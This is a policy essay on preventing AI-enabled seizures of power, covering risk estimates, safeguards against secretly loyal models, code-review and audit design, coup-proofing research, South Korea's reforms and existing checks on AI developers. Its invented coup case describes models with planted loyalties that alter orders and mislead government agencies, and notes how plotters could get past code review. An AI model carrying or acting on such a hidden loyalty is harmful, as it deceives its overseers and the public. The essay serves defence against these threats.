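Few people have estimated the risk of a small group taking control through AI. In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), an essay that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, a writer who posts as nonplus gives a probability of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. By this estimate, most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes involving only company leaders add up to about 8 per cent. Nonplus thinks these routes are less likely mainly because the company's own government could notice its growing power and step in.

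These figures assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who sees an even chance that both assumptions hold would halve the figures, to about 11.5 and 4 per cent, and then add any risk from other scenarios. The ranges are wide, and nonplus says they mix gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feeling. They show how one writer ranks the dangers, but a government can't use them to work out how often such things happen.

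They also concern control of humanity's future, which is much harder to get than control of one capital for a week, and they aren't about countries that have just survived an attempt. In the invented case, the government could certainly stop the company once it knew, but it didn't find out until the fourth day. Afterwards it would watch the company closely, so a second attempt by the company might be less likely. But ministers would be close to powerful seized models and to a company that needed their goodwill, which would make an alliance between a leader and an AI company easier than before.

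A government's ability to stop a company also depends on how far that company is ahead of its competitors. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) expects people to rely increasingly on AI to protect them from other AI. In June 2026 she judged the leading American companies to be within a few months of one another. If one of them pulled far ahead, a government's only comparable defense might be that company's own models.

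### Rules, technical enforcement and shared access

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards against seizures of power by company leaders and heads of government. They start with rules on what AI may be used for, which developers would write into their contracts with governments and into the model specification, a document that describes how a model should behave and guides its training. The rules would require models to obey the law and refuse to help anyone evade the developer's security or give a model a secret loyalty. They would also bar any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup, and bar governments from using AI for partisan ends.

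In the invented case, a rule that models must refuse to plant loyalties would have helped only if the six had needed AI to do the work. They would then have had to do it by hand or recruit more engineers, any of whom might have talked. A purchasing rule would have helped more. If the twelve agencies had bought their models from four developers, with three agencies using each, the corrupted models could have misled three agencies. But they couldn't have convinced officials there that the rest of the government had accepted a new leadership, because the other nine agencies would have been working normally. Davidson and colleagues note, in discussing military systems, that having several suppliers offers little protection if they all build their products with the same developer's AI.

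Technical measures enforce the rules, and they have to work against a company's own senior executives, who are the most serious threat. Davidson and colleagues want different teams to control different stages of training and several people to review all the code. They also want a team of friendly attackers to try to plant a secret loyalty under realistic conditions, which tests the whole system, including the audits for such loyalties.

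Code review works only if the plotters can't review one another. Suppose the five associates are among the company's 120 engineers and one of them submits a change to the training code. If a computer picks a reviewer at random from the other 119, the chance of picking another plotter is 4 in 119, or about 3 per cent. With two reviewers, the chance that both are plotters is below 0.1 per cent. But if the plotter can withdraw the change and resubmit it to a single new random reviewer each time, he or she has about a 50 per cent chance of getting another plotter within twenty tries. The company should therefore keep the original reviewers for any resubmitted change. Honest reviewers might still miss a well-disguised malicious change.

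Davidson and colleagues also want several groups to have access to the best AI and to information about how the company uses it. These could include employees, outside auditors, government experts and legislators from all the major parties. Models could alert some of these people if anyone asked for help with a coup. Rose Hadshar similarly favours giving several branches of government access to the best systems, according to a summary of her interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. In the invented case, outside experts with an equally capable model could have checked the agencies' messages for signs of tampering.

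Some checks don't need AI. Suppose the models altered 600 of the 90,000 orders they handled, spread evenly over the four days. If officials had phoned to confirm 300 randomly chosen orders on the first day, they would have had about an 87 per cent chance of picking at least one altered order. The calls would have to use lines that the models couldn't access.

A leader who wanted power could abolish many of these safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues admit this but expect the safeguards to help anyway. A government can't change the terms of a contract alone, and other powerful people would resist losing their access. Many possible plotters would also act only if an easy chance came up. The head of the company might never have begun the attempt if it had meant explaining to 120 engineers why code reviews had stopped. Removing easy chances is especially valuable because punishment deters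 plotters least when they expect to win.

### Dividing armed force among rivals

Rulers have long tried to stop coups by a similar method, counterbalancing, which divides armed force among organisations under separate commanders. A president might keep a presidential guard or a militarised police force outside the army's control and close enough to the capital to resist it.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who maintain rival security forces. Her later book draws on records of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. In sixteen coup attempts that she studied closely, the rival forces' own reasons to fight back mattered more than any difficulty they might have created for plotters trying to coordinate. Members of a presidential guard, for example, resist because they expect a new military ruler to disband or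 demote them.

But De Bruin didn't find fewer coup attempts in countries that counterbalanced. An attempt became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force, perhaps because the army resented it. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* notes that she couldn't rule out the opposite explanation, that rulers create new forces when they already expect a coup. The risk of an attempt rose after rulers created militias and intelligence services, but not measurably after they created presidential guards or militarised police. An armed rival also makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but another attempt two years later became a civil war.

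Jerg Gutmann, who ran the three million coup regressions with Gassebner and Voigt, says his research also left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. Rulers still use it, and Kyzym (2025) found in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* that dictators do so somewhat more after a failed coup, as in Sierra Leone and Turkey.

These results come from conventional coups. In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) says her book is about traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States, and doesn't cover self-coups. A presidential guard would not protect against a president who ordered the guard to close parliament.

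### When AI replaces the subordinates

Counterbalancing works because soldiers care about what happens to them after a coup. An AI model has no rank or pension to lose, so a ministry can't assume that a second supplier's model will resist a plot run through the first. But the second supplier's staff have a reason to notice tampering and report it, because a new ruler who controlled the first supplier would probably cancel their contracts. A government should therefore make sure each supplier's staff can see enough to raise an alarm.

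Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises his *Foreign Affairs* article with the security expert Bruce Schneier. They argue that AI offers dictators closer surveillance of their subordinates and, eventually, a way to replace them. But the ruler comes to depend on a few engineers to build and maintain the AI, and can't judge their work. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who came to choose emperors. The engineers could delay a warning or disable a camera feed while a rival marched on the capital.

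The six organisers of the invented plot were people of this kind, and a government that fires them still needs somebody to do their work. If Gunitsky and Schneier are right, counterbalancing should apply to the engineers, with separate teams under different employers maintaining the systems that protect the head of government, the legislature and the courts. This advice would no longer apply if AI could maintain itself. Gunitsky doesn't expect that in the foreseeable future, but he mentions a prominent AI researcher who thinks it will happen soon.

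Many countries will also rent their AI from abroad. In June 2026 an American export order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched both models off for everyone until the order was lifted on 30 June. A foreign supplier can refuse to help with a coup, but it can also leave ministries without a working system. A country that rents its models would be safer with suppliers from more than one jurisdiction.

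For armed robots, Davidson and colleagues suggest limiting how many one officer can command, or requiring several people to approve large operations. They also tentatively suggest forbidding fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down a domestic uprising. An off switch that doesn't depend on the AI would provide a last resort. These measures keep people in positions where they can refuse. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that even a regime with excellent AI surveillance still relies on enforcers who may disobey, though that would change if robots did the enforcing.

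A frightened government may prefer to use AI to look for disloyal staff. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, by Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), explains why this goes wrong in autocracies, and the reasoning applies to democracies too. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging people. Suppose the AI company has six plotters and 3,000 innocent staff. A low threshold might catch five plotters but also flag 150 innocent people, while a high one might flag only 15 innocent people but catch just two plotters. Better software reduces both kinds of error, but plotters are so rare that most of the people it flags will still be innocent.

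Surveillance can also weaken the officials who might stop a self-coup. A monitoring system that a government installs to catch future plotters could later help a president find officials who hesitated over an illegal order. Nagawa's *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* describes civil servants who delay, leak and refuse to cooperate as a quiet protection for democracy, and warns that autocrats could use AI to find them. Democracies would need new laws to protect these civil servants.

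### Whether sharing access creates more plotters

One objection to letting five bodies use a powerful AI system is that people in any of them could misuse it. De Bruin's results strengthen this objection, because dividing armed force made coup attempts less likely to succeed but no less frequent.

Suppose one body has exclusive access, there is a 2 per cent chance that its leaders will attempt a coup within ten years, and half of such attempts succeed, so the chance of a successful coup is 1 per cent. If five bodies have access and each has the same 2 per cent chance of trying, the chance of at least one attempt is almost 10 per cent. Sharing access then makes a successful coup less likely only if fewer than about one in ten attempts succeed. That may be realistic when four equally capable rivals are watching, but an attempt would still be nearly five times as likely, and even failed attempts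 can do great damage.

A government can reduce this risk by giving the five bodies shared access to an AI system without giving each a copy. They could send their questions to one secure site, which would log each question for the others to read. Anyone who used the system to plan a coup would then leave evidence that the other four bodies could see. Five separate copies of the weights would give thieves five targets and make secret use much easier.

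How widely to share an AI capability also depends on what it can do. Davidson and colleagues weigh the danger of a coup against the danger that terrorists or foreign enemies get hold of the capability. They would share strategic advice widely, including with every political party. They would give hacking tools first to people who protect essential systems, under supervision. They would limit access to weapons research to a few people, with oversight from several government bodies. In their view, the worst arrangement is for one person or group to have sole access to any of these capabilities.

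Taking away exclusive access to an AI system may itself provoke another attempt. According to Hamilton College, De Bruin studied Burundi and Guinea-Bissau and found that peace agreements bringing former enemies into the state can make coups more likely, because the existing elite fears losing status. Ministers or executives who lose sole control of an AI system may have a similar fear. Nobody appears to have tested this, but if the comparison holds, monitoring should be strictest in the first year after the change.

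### South Korea's reforms

South Korea's National Assembly amended the Martial Law Act in July 2025 to guard against a second attempt by a head of government. The changes make it easier for members to meet and vote down a martial law decree, as they did with Yoon's. Soldiers and police may no longer enter the Assembly under martial law without the speaker's permission, and nobody may obstruct members trying to get in.

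A president who is willing to break the constitution may also break this law. The law mainly helps the officer who receives the order, because the officer can tell at once that the order is illegal. An AI system could follow such a clear rule more easily than a general duty to protect democracy.

The amendment wouldn't have helped in the invented case, because nobody sent soldiers to parliament. Plotters who control the government's messages can stop a legislature from meeting by keeping its members from hearing about the emergency. In December 2024 opposition leader Lee Jae Myung used a live video stream to call people to the Assembly. A legislature shouldn't have to rely on a commercial video service that plotters might also compromise. It could keep a printed list of members' addresses and adopt a rule that members who lose contact go to an agreed meeting place.

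The other reform concerns the Defense Counterintelligence Command, a military agency meant to catch spies, which helped carry out Yoon's plan. Chun Doo-hwan headed an earlier version of it when he seized power in 1979. President Moon Jae-in abolished that version in 2018 after learning that it had prepared plans for martial law, but its replacement kept many of the same functions.

In January 2026 an advisory committee to South Korea's defence ministry recommended dissolving the military's counterintelligence command and dividing its work. Ministry investigators would take over criminal cases, a separate unit would inspect security, and a new agency would handle counterintelligence. The collection of information on officers' reputations would end. These changes would prevent one commander from both gathering secrets about colleagues and arresting people. The plan also carries a risk, because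 De Bruin found more coup attempts after governments created intelligence services, though mostly in countries unlike South Korea. The events of 2018 are the more relevant warning. Renaming an AI security office changes little if the same few people keep the same access.

### Existing checks on AI developers

The checks that leading AI companies already face mostly weren't designed to catch coups, but some of them might.

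Evaluators who work inside the companies have the best chance of blocking a second attempt. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

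An evaluator in the invented company might have seen the same odd instruction as one of the forty staff and would have had less to fear from reporting it, but would have needed access to the training records and permission to look for hidden loyalties. Redactions could also hide the evidence. When METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up in November 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable commercial and safety concern, but a plotter could give the same reason. Evaluators therefore need the right to show unredacted evidence of tampering to a court or a legislative committee.

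Anthropic's ownership provides a different kind of check. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share held by a company they own. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

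Public shareholders have almost no power to restrain the founders. Spreading control over seven people is safer than giving it to one, if they are willing to oppose one another. A board chosen by the trust could act against an executive who was plotting, but somebody would first have to tell it, because voting rights don't reveal a hidden loyalty.

State laws rely more on what companies disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

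A company head who is planning a coup won't report it, and a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of such a company's revenue. California's law also defines incidents mainly as deaths, major damage and models escaping their developer's control, so a model that secretly obeys the company's head might not count until somebody got hurt.

California's whistleblower protection is more useful against a company's leaders, but the special protection in SB 53 covers only employees whose work deals with the risk of such incidents. An engineer who checked models for safety would qualify, but a receptionist who overheard a remark would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

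Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could find a plot if the auditors examined the models and training data, but probably not if they only checked that the company had followed its own published procedures. A year between audits is also long enough for someone to train a secret loyalty into a model and delete the records.

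On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a voluntary commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and that no public authority will receive reports or impose penalties. If a company's head controls its board, such an audit is unlikely to expose that person.

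| Check | Could it detect a plot by the company's leaders? | Does it cover a head of government's own use of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes, if they can examine training | No, unless the company is involved |
| Anthropic's trust and founders' vote | No, but the board could act on a warning | No |
| Incident reports in California and New York | Only if somebody at the company reports it | No |
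| California's whistleblower protection | Yes, if an employee speaks up | No, unless the company's staff see it |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Possibly, if they examine models and data | No |
| White House commitment | Unlikely | No |

All of these checks apply to companies, while most of the risk in nonplus's estimate involves heads of government. A government might also take over a company. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that the US Constitution lets the government take any private property, including company shares, as long as it pays just compensation. The founders' special share would offer little protection against that. Davidson and colleagues advise against putting all advanced AI development in one national project, because if that project's models had a secret loyalty, nobody outside it would have comparable systems to help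 find it.

The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. This could help expose an attempt to seize power by a company's leaders, but it wouldn't expose one by a president who had chosen the evaluators. The legislature in the invented case should have the government and the opposition choose inspectors jointly, and should give them the same access to AI systems in ministries and the army as in companies. The inspectors should report to a committee that the opposition can convene. Ministers will probably support inspecting companies and resist inspections of their own offices, so the legislature should put both kinds of inspection in one bill.
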